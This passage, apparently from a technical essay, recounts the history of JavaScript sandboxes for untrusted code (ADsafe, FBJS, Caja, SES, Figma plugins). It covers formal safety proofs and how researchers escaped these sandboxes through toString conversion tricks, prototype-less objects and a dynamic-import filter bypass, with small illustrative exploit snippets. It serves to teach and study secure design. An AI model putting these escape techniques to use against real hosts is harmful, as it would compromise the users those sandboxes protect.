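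Here is the same mistake in a made-up library that paints walls in any colour except blue:

```
// the host's library
function paint(colour) {
    if (/blue/.test(colour)) { return "refused"; }
    return "painted " + colour;
}

// the guest's program
var calls = 0;
var fickle = {
    toString: function () {
        calls += 1;
        return calls === 1 ? "green" : "blue";
    }
};

paint("blue");                  // "refused"
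paint(fickle);                  // "painted blue"
```

The object `fickle` counts how often the engine has converted it. It gives "green" the first time and "blue" every time after that. The last line runs as follows:

| Step | What happens | Text that the conversion gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guest passes `fickle` to `paint` | none yet |
| 2 | The pattern test converts `fickle` | "green" |
| 3 | The test finds no "blue", and `paint` continues | none |
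| 4 | `paint` converts `fickle` again to build its result | "blue" |

The test in step 2 was correct for the text it received, but the library kept the object instead of that text, and the object gave a different text in step 4. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It often arises when two programs run at once and one changes a value while the other is using it. For instance, *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* describes how attacks on operating systems can make the arguments a security wrapper checks differ from those the kernel uses. In JavaScript, a guest doesn't need a second program or good timing, because the library itself calls the guest's function for both the check and the use.

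Politz and colleagues found the flaw in `style` with a type checker, a tool that tracks what kinds of values can reach each line. In their demonstration, they passed an object that returned a harmless word the first time it was read and a web address the second time. In Firefox, a style could load a file that contained JavaScript, so an advertisement that had passed JSLint could run any code.

ADsafe had two defences that should have prevented this. The library's type tests used the `typeof` operator, which reports whether something is a string or an object without converting it, but the `style` method didn't test its value this way. JSLint was also meant to stop guests from defining `toString` or `valueOf` on their objects, but the object in the demonstration still defined `toString`.

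Crockford added a function, `string_check`, that checks that a value is a string before the library works with it. A JavaScript string can't change and contains no guest code, so any test it passes still holds when the library uses it. Eighteen functions in the library now call `string_check`. Politz and colleagues report that only `style` was exploitable, though the others could have misbehaved if given an object.

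### Two conversions in `idx`

FBJS should have been immune to this problem, since `idx` was supposed to work on the final string. When Maffeis and Taly examined the version that Facebook was running in March 2009, they found that this wasn't quite true. In condensed form, `idx` did this:

```
if (key instanceof Object || forbidden[key]) { return "bad"; }
return key;
```

The lookup in `forbidden` converts `key` to a string, because property names are strings. If the name is not on the list, `idx` returns the original `key`, and the engine converts it again to read the property. An object like `fickle` could therefore convert to an allowed name for the lookup and a forbidden one, such as `caller`, for the read.

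The first half of the condition guarded against this. `key instanceof Object` was meant to detect every object so that `idx` could refuse it. But `instanceof` follows the prototype chain, and this test returns true only if the chain leads to `Object.prototype`. An object without a prototype is therefore accepted as if it were a string or a number. `Object.prototype` itself has no prototype, and in Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera the test also missed `window`. FBJS prevented guest code from reaching either object.

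It left scope objects within reach, and in Safari these had no prototype. Maffeis and Taly could therefore use the leak that Facebook had left open a few months earlier to defeat `idx` and escape from the sandbox again. This time Safari's departure from the standard helped the attacker. The third edition required engines to create these scope objects like ordinary objects, with `Object.prototype` on their prototype chain, and the guard would have caught them if Safari had done so.

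Facebook responded by changing `ref` to detect Safari and test whether `this` was an object that could get past `instanceof`, but left `idx` as it was. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly were not satisfied with this repair in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers*. Some browser might have other objects without a prototype that a guest could reach without using `this`, and such an object would still defeat `idx`. `idx` also refused every ordinary object as a property name, which made FBJS stricter than necessary.

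They proposed to convert the name once and keep the result:

```
var name = "" + key;                        // the only conversion
return forbidden[name] ? "bad" : name;
```

The guest's `toString` still runs and can return any text. But the engine now receives the same string that `idx` looked up, so it never uses a second result from `toString`. The guard against objects is therefore unnecessary, even if some browser has an object that can get past it.

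This short version can change the behaviour of an honest program in rare cases. To evaluate `obj[key]`, the engine evaluates `obj` and then `key`, converts the value of `obj` to an object if necessary, and then converts the value of `key` to a string. Each step can run guest code or raise an error, so converting the key earlier may change the order in which these happen. Adding an empty string can also call `valueOf` where a property access would call `toString`.

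For hosts that needed exact behaviour, Maffeis and colleagues used the attacker's technique. Their full version of `idx` returns a new object with a trusted `toString`, which the engine calls when it would have converted the guest's value. This function converts the value, checks the resulting string against the list and returns that same string if it is allowed.

FBJS stored its list of forbidden names as an ordinary JavaScript object, which inherited properties such as `toString` from `Object.prototype`. Looking up "toString" in the list therefore found the inherited function, which FBJS treated as a match. FBJS allowed `({}).toString()` but raised an error for `({})["toString"]()`, though nobody had put `toString` on the list. This inconsistency was harmless because it only made FBJS refuse a call that it allowed in another form.

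### Checks inside the guest's heap

All these checks depended on things the guest could also reach or influence. The engine found `ref` by searching scopes, one of which the guest could change. The ADsafe test got its text from a function the guest had written, and the guard in `idx` relied on a prototype that some objects lacked. A check written in the guest's language has to use that language's variables, conversions and built-in functions, and is only as reliable as they are while a hostile program runs beside it.

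In 2009 Phu Phung, David Sands and Andrey Chudnov published a method that, instead of rewriting the guest's program, wrapped the browser's sensitive built-in functions before the guest started. Each wrapper applied a security policy and then called the original function if the policy allowed it. Maffeis and colleagues found that this system, too, could check one text and use another. Its developers fixed the flaw.

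They also pointed out that wrapping was unsound in the browsers of the time because a guest could sometimes restore the originals. In Firefox, for example, when a program deleted the global variable `Array`, the browser put back the built-in `Array` with its original methods, without any wrappers.

*Safe Wrappers and Sane Policies for Self Protecting JavaScript* (Magazinius, 2012) reported a range of vulnerabilities in the 2009 implementation and found that writing policies for it was error-prone. It proposed a systematic way to avoid these flaws, including policies that the attacker's code could not affect through side effects. This rules out cases like `fickle`, where inspecting a value runs the guest's function and changes what the next inspection returns.

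A host can protect checks that run in the guest's heap, but only by adding more checks. The full replacement for `idx` needs JavaScript's built-in `String` function, so trusted code saves a copy as `$String` before any guest runs. To stop the guest from overwriting the copy, the static checker rejects every name that begins with a dollar sign. A guest could still compute such a name at run time, so `idx` has to reject it then. `idx` therefore helps protect a variable it depends on, and if either the checker or `idx` misses a way to reach `$String`, the guest can disable `idx`.

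## What could be proved about a subset, and what did the proofs assume?

Researchers found the holes in FBJS and ADsafe one at a time, and fixing one didn't show that none remained. Code review didn't settle the question either. According to Politz and colleagues, an outside team that reviewed Caja complained that no document stated which properties the code had to maintain or where it enforced them. Starting in 2009, several groups tried to prove that no program in a subset could get certain powers. They succeeded for some subsets, and their failed attempts revealed many of the flaws described in earlier sections.

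### The language as a set of rules

A proof about all programs needs an exact description of what any program does. The JavaScript standard gives one in more than 200 pages of prose and pseudocode, with some ambiguities. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly turned its third edition into an *operational semantics*, a set of rules that break a program's execution into small steps. Maffeis and Taly write each state of the execution as a triple *H, l, t*. *H* is the heap, *l* is the scope in which the engine currently looks up variables, and *t* is what remains of the program. A rule gives the next state. One of the simplest removes the brackets around a finished value:

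> *H, l, (v)* → *H, l, v*

Other rules follow the prototype chain or call `toString` when an object has to become a string. The whole set fills about 60 pages.

With these rules, the claim "no program in this subset ever obtains `window`" becomes a mathematical statement about sequences of states. It can be proved by showing that it holds at the start and that no rule can make it false. Maffeis and Taly did this by hand, which they call "possible, but taxing".

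### Jt, Js and Jg

They defined three subsets, each by what it leaves out of the language:

| Subset | What it removes | What its programs cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Jt | `a[b]`, the `in` operator, loops over property names, and the names `eval`, `Function`, `constructor`, `hasOwnProperty` and `propertyIsEnumerable` | Use a property name that is neither in their text nor on a fixed list |
| Js | All of the above, plus `this`, `with`, `valueOf`, `sort`, `concat` and `reverse` | Also obtain a scope object |
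| Jg | Everything Jt removes, plus `valueOf`, `sort`, `concat` and `reverse` | Also obtain `window`, if `this` never refers to it |

The guarantee for Jt is their Theorem 1. For a program *p* in Jt, let *A(p)* be all the property names that the engine looks up or sets while *p* runs, and *N(p)* all the names written in its text. Variables count too, because the third edition stored them as properties of scope objects. Then:

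> *A(p)* ⊆ *N(p)* ∪ *P*<sub>nat</sub>

*P*<sub>nat</sub> is a fixed set of names that the engine may use even if the program doesn't mention them. It contains the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which index arrays, and eleven words: `toString`, `toNumber`, `valueOf`, `length`, `prototype`, `constructor`, `message`, `arguments`, `Object`, `Array` and `RegExp`. Take this program:

```
var book = { title: "Emma", pages: 474 };
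var label = "Book: " + book;
```

Here *N(p)* is {`book`, `title`, `pages`, `label`}. To join the text and the object in the second line, the engine also looks up `valueOf` and `toString`. Neither name appears in the program, but both are in *P*<sub>nat</sub>, as the theorem requires. The name `cookie` is in neither set, so this program cannot read a property called `cookie`, and a checker can establish that with a word search. If Jt allowed computed property names such as `book["ti" + "tle"]`, a word search could miss properties that the program reads.

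The price is the usual way of reading an array. Even ADsafe accepted `prices[+i]`, but Jt has no square-bracket access at all, and Maffeis and Taly suggest these replacements:

```
x = a[n];       // becomes  x = a.slice(n, n + 1).pop();
a[n] = e;       // becomes  a.splice(n, 1, e);
```

The first copies a single element into a new array and takes it out again. They concede that this is slower and may annoy programmers. But losing square-bracket access might have affected fewer programs than one would expect. They cite a survey of 8,379 small web applications in which only 6.5% of those for Microsoft's Windows Live and 16.4% of those for Google used it.

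Theorem 1 makes a denylist enforceable without run-time checks, but it doesn't specify which names belong on the list. It also assumes the heap initially contains only the language's built-in objects, so it doesn't hold if the host has added a method like `evalMe`.

Js protects scope objects, which guests had used to replace Facebook's `ref`. It does so by banning all use of `this` and of `with`, a statement that makes an object's properties available as variables. Most object-oriented JavaScript uses `this`, so existing libraries would need extensive rewriting. In return, a host can safely rename a Js program's variables. FBJS relied on renaming to keep applications apart, but its prefixes sometimes changed what a program did. For example, calling `toString()` with no object in front of it normally returns "[object Window]", but the renamed call `a12345_toString()` raises an error because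 no such function exists. Maffeis and Taly proved that renaming never changes a Js program's behaviour, as long as the new names are unused and a fixed list of built-in names stays as it is.

Of the three subsets, Jg is the closest to FBJS because it keeps `this`. But its theorem applies to a hypothetical JavaScript in which `this` never refers to `window`. Facebook's repaired function, `$FBJS.ref`, was supposed to enforce that condition in a real browser. Maffeis and Taly argued informally that it did and left the proof for later. So the theorem that a working product could most easily have used assumed that a run-time check would work, and a check of that kind had just failed.

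### Keeping guests apart

These theorems are about protecting a page from guest code. A page that hosts several guest programs also has to protect them from one another, and *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) showed that FBJS did not. All applications on a Facebook page shared the built-in functions, and in JavaScript a function is an object that can hold properties. One application could attach a message to the shared `toString` function, and another could read it there. An application could also replace a method that Facebook's library called on a built-in function. The library then passed the replacement method an object that gave access to `window`, which broke the whole sandbox. Facebook was still fixing this when the paper was written.

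The same approach revealed three escapes in ADsafe, which Crockford promptly fixed. One library function returned its own `this`, another had the conversion flaw from the previous section, and a third returned an object that exposed real page elements.

The remedy studied was the *object capability*, an object reference that serves as permission to use the object. A program's *authority* is an upper limit on everything it could read or write, including through objects it reaches indirectly. A language is *authority safe* if it meets two conditions. Running one program can change another's authority only if the two are already connected, and the second program can then gain at most the first's authority and access to newly created objects.

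Suppose a host gives a weather guest a reference to a thermometer and a chess guest a reference to a board. If neither guest can write anything that the other can read, authority safety guarantees that neither can influence the other, whatever their code does. The host doesn't have to read either program, but it does have to be careful about which references it hands out. The guarantee no longer holds if the host gives both guests the same writable notepad.

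Maffeis and colleagues proved that every capability-safe language is authority safe, and that the core of Cajita, Caja's stricter dialect, is capability safe. But Cajita had no formal specification, so they inferred its rules from Google's implementation and simplified them. The proof also assumes that the two functions through which Cajita code reads and writes properties behave correctly, for example that the reading function never returns `eval`. They state that their result concerns Cajita's design, not the code Google was running. In their model, the guests run one after another, but on a real page a mouse click can start any guest's code again later.

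### Can a library leak what it hides?

Even in a safe language, a careless library can give away the object it is supposed to protect. Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011), illustrate this with a log to which guests may add entries but which they may not read. In slightly adapted form:

```
var log = [];                               // private to the host
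var api = {
    push:  function (x)    { log.push(x); },
    store: function (i, x) { log[i] = x; }
};
```

Neither function returns the array. But `store` accepts any property name, not only a number, so a guest can store its own function in the log under the name "push". When the guest then calls `api.push`, the host's code calls the guest's function as a method of `log`, so `this` inside that function is the private array. Each function looks harmless, and the array leaks only when a guest calls `store` before `push`.

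The team's tool, ENCAP, covers every order at once. It collects facts about which objects each variable and property might refer to, ignoring the sequence of the program's statements. It represents the attacker by rules that let a guest call any function it can reach with any value it can reach. For the log, the tool works roughly as follows:

1. `store` can put any guest value under any name, so `log.push` might be a guest function.
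2. `api.push` calls `log.push`, so a guest function might run with `log` as its `this`.
3. A guest function can save its `this`, so a guest variable might refer to `log`.

ENCAP keeps adding facts until no rule yields a new one. If it then finds no guest variable that might refer to a protected object, the library is safe against every guest in the model. ENCAP may report leaks from sequences that can't happen, but the team proved that it misses no leak within the model.

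ENCAP found a flaw in ADsafe that several years of scrutiny had missed and that could have given guest code access to the whole page in browsers of the time. After repairing it, Taly and colleagues proved that the library does not leak, but their proof covers only a language they call SESlight. SESlight starts from strict mode, a restricted form of JavaScript that the standard's fifth edition introduced in December 2009. It makes the built-in objects unchangeable and requires each call to `eval` to list the variables that the new code may use.

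The team chose SESlight because programs in the third edition of JavaScript could not be analyzed this way. In that edition, a program could add a property with a computed name to `Object.prototype`. Some scope objects inherited from `Object.prototype`, so the new property could change which variable a name referred to, and nobody could work that out from the program's text. No browser implemented SESlight. The team described how to imitate it with a start-up script and a checker in a browser that supported strict mode, but Politz and colleagues point out that no browser fully supported strict mode at the time.

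### ADsafety

Politz and colleagues instead verified ADsafe's actual library for the JavaScript that browsers were running. They first asked Crockford what ADsafe was supposed to guarantee, and named the resulting definition ADsafety. It requires that, if the page leaves the built-in prototypes alone and every guest passes JSLint, guests cannot load new code, affect the page outside their own area, get a direct reference to a page element, or communicate with each other.

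The team used type checking. A *type* describes a set of values, and they defined one called Widget for everything a guest may handle. It includes simple values such as numbers and strings, objects whose permitted properties hold Widget values, and functions that take and return Widget values. Real page elements have the type HTML, which is not part of Widget. If every expression in a guest's program has the type Widget throughout its run, the guest never holds a page element.

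The library has to preserve this however badly a guest behaves. ADsafe called its wrappers around page elements Bunches, and each Bunch had a method `append`. JSLint accepted this misuse of it:

```
var f = someBunch.append;
f(900, true, "junk", -7);
```

The arguments are nonsense, and since the call has no object in front of it, `this` is `window`. The checker must therefore assume that `append` may receive any number of Widget values and a `this` that is either a Widget value or `window`. Every function the library offers to guests gets this type. The first line of `append` raises an error if `this` is `window`, and the type checker accounts for that test when checking the later lines. If Crockford had forgotten the test, the line `return this` at the end would have caused a type error, because the function might then have returned `window` to a guest.

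The type checker checked the library's 1,800 lines in 20 seconds, but the preparation took much longer. In the later version of the work, Politz and colleagues count 322 type annotations and about 500 lines describing the browser's own functions. They also had to rewrite the test of `this` in 48 methods into a form the checker could handle. Eleven lines remained unverified, including `reject_name`, the function that decides whether a property name is forbidden, so the proof relied on people reading the code for the denylist.

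The proof also needed a description of what JSLint accepts. The team used Widget as that description and tested it on ADsafe's sample programs and on programs that should fail. The tests exposed a mismatch between Widget and JSLint. JSLint was supposed to reject property names that begin and end with underscores, but it accepted them when they were quoted inside an object literal. A guest could therefore give its own object the private property that marks a Bunch. The library would then treat that object as a Bunch and pass a real page element to one of the guest's functions. Crockford had promised a reward for a malicious program that JSLint's ADsafe option would pass, and he acknowledged that he owed it.

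Besides the conversion flaw in `style`, type checking revealed that the method `getStyle` didn't check the property name it received. A guest could use it to reach a prototype that all the page's style objects shared, and so interfere with other guests. Crockford fixed this too, but then pointed out that guests could still leave each other messages on built-in functions such as `concat`, much as in FBJS, and withdrew the claim that they could not communicate.

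| Claim about guests | Outcome |
|---|---|
| They cannot load new code | Proved for the repaired library |
| They cannot get a direct reference to a page element | Proved for the repaired library |
| They cannot affect the page outside their own area | Not proved; it depends partly on JSLint's checks of HTML, which the team did not model |
| They cannot communicate with each other | False |

### Which assumptions held?

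All these theorems are conditional, and several of the conditions failed outside the papers:

| Assumption | Proofs that needed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The host has not added dangerous methods to built-in prototypes | The theorems on Jt, Js and Jg; ADsafety | Failed on about a third of popular sites |
| The browser follows the standard | The theorems on Jt, Js and Jg; Cajita | Failed; browsers disagreed about `this` and added features of their own |
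| The language remains at its third edition | All except the proof for SESlight | Failed; the fifth edition appeared in December 2009 |
| The browser runs the restricted language | The proof for SESlight | Not true when the proof appeared |
| The model of the checker is right | ADsafety | Failed once, in JSLint; afterwards supported only by tests |
| The model matches the running code | Cajita | Nobody had shown it |

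The proof in ADsafety also depended on those 500 lines about the browser being correct, as Politz and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote the lines from their own and other developers' knowledge of which functions are dangerous, and they report no case in which the lines were wrong.

Changes to the language are the hardest of these problems to fix, because neither a host nor a sandbox's designer controls them. In 2009, *getters*, functions that run when a program reads a property, were a browser extension outside the standard. Maffeis and Taly noted that ADsafe and FBJS kept them out by banning names that begin with an underscore. The standard's fifth edition made getters part of the language, with a syntax that needs no underscore. It also added `Object.keys`, which lists an object's property names. Jt bans the loop that does this, but its list of removed names predates `Object.keys`, so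 Theorem 1 does not carry over to the newer language unless somebody extends the list and checks the proof again. Browsers had already moved to the fifth edition when Politz and colleagues published their fuller account in 2014, but their proof still modelled the third, as they acknowledged in a footnote.

A fair objection is therefore that the proofs certified a language that was becoming obsolete. Even while that language was current, proving one part of a system safe did not protect the rest. After the 2009 theorems, researchers found three more escapes from ADsafe in 2010 and further flaws in 2011. These were in the library and in JSLint, which the theorems didn't cover, so they don't contradict the theorems. But a publisher who had read only that a subset had been proved safe would have wrongly concluded that the whole system was safe.

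Maffeis and Taly nonetheless thought proof was the right solution, and the flaws are good evidence for their view. Companies had put significant effort into these systems and still missed errors that appeared as soon as somebody tried to write down why the systems were safe. The type checker also detected older ADsafe flaws that others had reported. When Crockford extended his library during the project, the team annotated the new methods and ran the check again without difficulty. Politz and colleagues advise designers of new sandboxes to write the type first and build the library to fit it.

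Rechecking a changed library took little work, but updating the model of JavaScript took a lot, and a proof stays current only if both are done. The fifth edition's strict mode helped by removing some of the features that had made the old language hard to reason about. In strict mode a plain function call no longer gives `window` as `this`, and variables are no longer properties of objects that inherit from `Object.prototype`. Taly and colleagues' rules for SESlight fill about 27 pages instead of 60, although they cover only some of the built-in objects.

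## What did Caja's successors keep, and what did they give up?

Google shut Caja down in January 2021, but newer sandboxes still use two of its ideas. A guest program should have only the powers the host gives it, and no guest should be able to change shared objects. The successors gave up most of the checking and rewriting of guest programs because JavaScript had changed enough that a host could prepare a safe environment and then run the guest's code nearly as written.

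### One narrow permission

In June 2008, Miller and colleagues presented Caja as the discovery that a subset of JavaScript is an *object-capability language*, meaning that a program's only powers are the object references it holds. A program starts with no powerful references and can get them only from code that already has them, so a host can refuse a power by not passing the reference. Jasvir Nagra, one of Caja's engineers, told a 2011 summit of the web-security group OWASP that the functions a host passes to a guest program are the policy.

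Suppose that a host wants a guest to count visits and do nothing else. The following code adapts an example from Caja's specification:

```
// the host's side
function makeCounter() {
    var count = 0;
    return caja.freeze({
        incr: function () { return count += 1; },
        decr: function () { return count -= 1; }
    });
}
var visits = makeCounter();
imports.countVisit = visits.incr;

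// the guest's program
countVisit();               // 1
```

`count` is a local variable, so it can't be reached by a property name, and only the functions inside `makeCounter` can use it. The guest receives one of these functions, `countVisit`, which lets it add one to the count and see the result, but not subtract or reset anything. The guest can still inflate the count by calling `countVisit` repeatedly, so the host has to decide whether that would matter.

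In ordinary JavaScript this precaution would be worthless, because the guest could still reach `Function` through `countVisit.constructor`. Caja closed such routes in several steps:

1. A translator, which the team called the cajoler, parsed the guest's program. It rejected nearly everything that the third edition of the language standard did not allow, even if the visitor's browser would have accepted it. It also rejected `with`, `eval` and names that end in two underscores.
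2. The cajoler turned the program into a function that received an object of imports from the host. Any variable that the guest used without declaring it became a property of that object. If a guest wrote `document`, it got whatever the host had supplied under that name, which might be nothing.
3. The cajoler inserted run-time checks into the program.
4. Caja made the built-in objects that guests shared unchangeable, so that one guest could not leave messages or traps on them for another.

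Miller and colleagues assumed that nobody could safely analyse JavaScript in depth before it runs, so they limited the static rules to simple points of syntax and left the rest to run-time checks.

The keyword `this` complicated the design. In *A Case Against Exophoric Functions* (May 2008), Hopwood, who designed the rival system Jacaranda, urged the Caja team to drop functions whose `this` could be bound to an outside object. Hopwood argued that a programmer would normally know which object `this` would be, so an ordinary function that named the object would do the same job more clearly. Hopwood wanted the team to make the change soon, to simplify Caja before its security review. The reviewers complained that no document stated which properties the code had to maintain, which suggests that complexity was still a problem. The review was also less external than its title implied, since four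 of its thirteen listed authors had written the specification.

Existing programs were another obstacle. Tobie Langel, a developer of the Prototype library, visited the Caja team in July 2008 and explained that Prototype's users routinely modified built-in objects. The same habit would have exposed many websites to ADsafe advertisements. Miller (2008) concluded in *Monkey patching safely with Valija* that Caja could still protect other programs from such code, although the code could never protect itself from them.

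Valija, the larger dialect, therefore gave each guest a private table for its changes to the prototypes. A guest could add a method like `shout` to all strings, and only that guest would see it. The team translated Valija into Cajita, the smaller dialect, so that a mistake in Valija's design would not endanger the host. The translation also made Valija run much more slowly than Cajita in Finifter and colleagues' benchmarks.

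### From 275 million users to retirement

In December 2008 Yahoo! launched a platform for outside applications in My Yahoo! and Yahoo! Mail, and used Caja to protect its users. Ben Laurie reckoned that this had suddenly given Caja 275 million users (quoted in Willison 2008). *Google Caja*, a reminiscence by one of Caja's designers, reports that Google also used Caja for a while to confine user-written programs in Google Apps Script.

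Caja's specification compared a guest to a program running under an operating system, and the host's functions to system calls. It warned that host code at this boundary had to maintain delicate conditions and was easy to get wrong. Several later flaws confirmed this. Caja's developers (2009) admitted that they had failed to close a hole in their wrappers for page elements. Guests could still call constructors meant for internal use, and Felix Lee of Yahoo! had turned this into a full escape in Internet Explorer 6 and 7. *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31* (Reid, 2016) reported that an optional wrapper for one of Google's loading functions checked its arguments too loosely and let guests call functions on the host page.

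Caja's treatment of HTML had security flaws as well. When a guest's HTML contained a forbidden element, Caja kept the element but renamed it to something harmless. Reid (2019) explained in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06* that browsers treat the contents of some elements as plain text, and that the new name could make the browser read that text as markup that Caja had never filtered. Michał Bentkowski, a Polish researcher, began his search for flaws with Google Docs, whose scripts used Caja. The flaws Google then patched could have let attackers run scripts on the Google Docs and Developers domains, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities in Caja Tool*.

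Google announced that it would archive Caja on 31 January 2021 and stop issuing patches, even for security problems. It said that nobody had kept Caja up to date with research on web security, and that Google's engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities as a result. Google recommended the Closure toolkit to people who used Caja to clean HTML and CSS, but named no replacement for running guests' JavaScript. The Closure Library was due to end in August 2024.

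Some software kept depending on Caja. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-32798* records that Jupyter Notebook, a tool for interactive programming, used an outdated version of Caja to clean its documents. An attacker could use a publicly known bypass to run code on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious notebook.

### What strict mode removed

In *Secure Distributed Programming On EcmaScript 5 HTML5 Platforms*, Miller called the third edition of JavaScript one of the hardest object-oriented languages to secure and the fifth one of the easiest. Securing the third edition had required Caja's complex translator, but for the fifth he needed only a start-up script. Miller says in *From E to ECMAScript and Back Again* that he and others drew on lessons from Caja when they helped design the fifth edition. *Google Caja* attributes `Object.freeze`, a function that makes an object's properties unchangeable,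 to his advocacy.

A program enters strict mode with the line `"use strict"`, which a sandbox can add to the guest's text. Several of the old routes then stop working:

| In the older language | In strict mode |
|---|---|
| A plain function call gives the function `window` as `this` | `this` is `undefined` |
| `with` turns an object's properties into variables | The engine rejects the program |
| A function can find its caller through `caller` | The attempt raises an error |
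| Writing to an unchangeable property fails silently | The attempt raises an error |

The last change helps the host as much as the guest. Miller and colleagues had worried that a guest might make a write in the host's code fail silently, and that the code would then continue as if the write had succeeded.

However, strict mode applies to the function that contains the word `this`, whoever calls it. The cat example from the first section returns `undefined` if its author writes it in strict mode. The `right` method on people.com, written in ordinary mode, would still return `window` to a strict guest. A strict program can also still get `window` by naming it directly. The host therefore has to control which objects and functions the guest can reach.

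### Frozen built-ins and compartments

*Secure ECMAScript*, or SES, does this with the features of the fifth edition and later ones. Its developers now speak of *Hardened JavaScript*. Van Cutsem, in *Object-capability security for JavaScript applications*, a lecture from 2022, describes it as strict-mode JavaScript with unchangeable built-in objects and no powerful global objects by default. A host sets it up as follows:

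1. Trusted code runs before any guest and freezes the built-in objects, together with everything they lead to.
2. The host creates a *compartment*. This has its own global object but shares the frozen built-ins with every other compartment. The new global object offers `Array` and `Math`, for example, but not `document`.
3. The host adds the functions that this guest needs, which SES calls endowments.
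4. The guest's program runs inside the compartment in strict mode. Any name it doesn't declare refers to the compartment's global object, not the host's.

The guest may now write `book["ti" + "tle"]`, which ADsafe and Jt both banned. Nobody has to know in advance which property names a program will compute, because the objects it can reach are supposed to be harmless whichever property it looks up. SES also replaces the built-in `Function`, so a guest that reaches a constructor can't use it to run code outside its compartment. These protections come from the environment and work the same way however the guest's code is written.

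The environment doesn't make the host's own functions safe, though. Van Cutsem shows this with a log that Alice's program should only write to and Bob's should only read. The host first gives both of them the whole log, an ordinary object with the methods `write` and `read`. If Bob turns hostile, he can do damage in several ways, and each needs its own remedy:

| What Bob can do | What prevents it |
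|---|---|
| Replace the built-in `push` that all arrays share | Running Alice and Bob in compartments |
| Replace the log's `write` method with his own | Calling `harden` on the log |
| Empty the log through the array that `read` returns | Returning a copy of the array |
| Write false entries | Giving Bob only `read` |

`Object.freeze` would not have been enough for the second row. It stops Bob from replacing `write`, but the function is itself an object, and he could still change its properties. SES's `harden` follows the references from an object and freezes everything it finds. In slightly shortened form, Van Cutsem's repaired version is:

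```
function makeLog() {
    const messages = [];
    function write(message) { messages.push(message); }
    function read() { return [...messages]; }
    return harden({ read, write });
}

const log = makeLog();
alice(log.write);
bob(log.read);
```

The three dots in `read` are the *spread operator*, which here copies the elements of `messages` into a new array, so Bob can change the copy without affecting the original. Only the first of the four remedies comes with the sandbox. The host's programmer has to think of the others, and if they forget the copy, Bob can delete every entry without breaking any rule of SES.

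Unlike Caja, compartments are now mostly used to isolate untrusted libraries that an application's own developers chose to install. According to figures Van Cutsem cites from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, the average modern web application had over 1,000 modules in 2018, and 97% of its code came from npm. LavaMoat, a tool built on Hardened JavaScript, puts each package in its own sandbox and generates a file that lists the powers each one needs. A reviewer can use the list to decide which packages to examine closely. Agoric, which funds work on Hardened JavaScript, uses it for programs that control digital assets on a blockchain.

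### Figma's change of engine

In 2019 the design company Figma let outside developers write plugins for its web-based editor, and it ran them with the *Realms shim*, a library from Agoric. A shim imitates a feature the language doesn't yet have, in this case a proposed way to give a program its own global object and built-ins inside the same engine. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) explains that the company chose the shim because plugins ran as fast as any other JavaScript and developers could use the browser's own debugger.

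On Saturday 14 September someone disclosed a way out of the sandbox in a public GitHub issue. Agoric produced a fix the same day, and Figma stopped approving new plugins. By Monday researchers had privately reported more vulnerabilities, and Figma had begun to build a replacement. On Wednesday it also blocked updates to existing plugins, because updates reached every user immediately and a developer who knew of a vulnerability could have exploited it. Figma shipped the replacement on 25 September. It examined the code of all published plugins and found no evidence that any had exploited the vulnerabilities.

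The vulnerabilities all arose because one engine held both host and guest objects, and the shim could treat a host object as a guest object, or the reverse. Such an error is serious because a guest may be able to follow a host object's prototype chain to the host's own `Function`.

Figma replaced the shim with QuickJS, a JavaScript engine written in C, which it compiled to WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers can run. The browser's engine still runs Figma's editor, but plugins run in QuickJS, which represents objects so differently that neither engine can treat the other's objects as its own. Some plugins became somewhat slower. Figma also said the switch was disruptive for developers, and gave this as one reason not to return to the shim even though Agoric had repaired it.

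Figma reviewed every new plugin by hand, but only to judge how well it worked for users. It used the sandbox as the security boundary because reviewers could miss malicious code.

### An import that no compartment could withhold

SES also had a serious escape in 2023, which GitLab's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) rates 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Guest code with no endowments could use the host's *dynamic import*, an expression that loads a module while the program runs, if the import came directly after a spread operator.

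In JavaScript, `import` is a keyword, even though a dynamic import looks like a function call. The engine doesn't look it up on a global object, so a compartment can't withhold it by leaving it off that object, as it does with `document`. A sandbox that runs guest code in an ordinary engine therefore has to find dynamic imports in the source text and disable them before passing the code to the engine.

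GitLab does not identify the component that failed, but judging by the trigger, it was very probably a remaining filter on program text. An import gives code the same power whatever comes before it, but the preceding characters matter in a text search because a single dot before a word normally marks a harmless property name, as in `parcels.import(list)`. A search that skips `import` after a dot to avoid false alarms will also skip it after the three dots of a spread operator.

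How much an attacker gained depended on the host:

| Host | What the guest could do |
|---|---|
| Web page with a well-configured content security policy | Probably load only modules that already belonged to the application |
| Web page without such a policy | Send data out through web addresses, or run code from the page's own origin |
| XS, an engine used with SES | Usually load module code only from the host's file system |
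| Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers | Run arbitrary code |

The maintainers released patches for six series of SES versions. Both workarounds in the advisory restrict the host and leave the guest's code unchanged. On the web, a strict *content security policy*, a list sent with a page of the sources from which the browser may load code, removes most of the threat. With XS, the developer can remove all of it by building a program that cannot load modules at run time, so no filter has to recognise the import.

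Caja would have rejected the expression because the third edition of ECMAScript reserved the word `import` for future use, and the cajoler rejected any use of a reserved word. It parsed programs under the old rules, so syntax that its designers had never seen could not reach the browser, but guest programs couldn't use new features until the team had updated the cajoler. SES instead accepts the syntax of the engine it runs on and has to block the dangerous exceptions with a small denylist. Its developers gave up an allowlist of syntax for speed and compatibility.

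### Were these only implementation errors?

Supporters of object capabilities can reply that none of these escapes discredits the design. In Caja's specification, Miller and colleagues had already distinguished hazards caused by bugs from those caused by the architecture, and discussed only the latter. The escapes from the Realms shim and SES happened because the software failed to enforce the rule that a guest may use only what it has received. Agoric and the SES maintainers fixed these failures quickly. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly had also proved that an idealised core of Cajita is capability safe, and no later break contradicts that proof.

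Supporters also make a positive case for object capabilities. Van Cutsem argues that tools that warn developers about vulnerable packages treat the symptoms, and that the root cause is that every package gets the full powers of the application. The designer who wrote *Google Caja* is still convinced that object capabilities are far better than what most software uses now.

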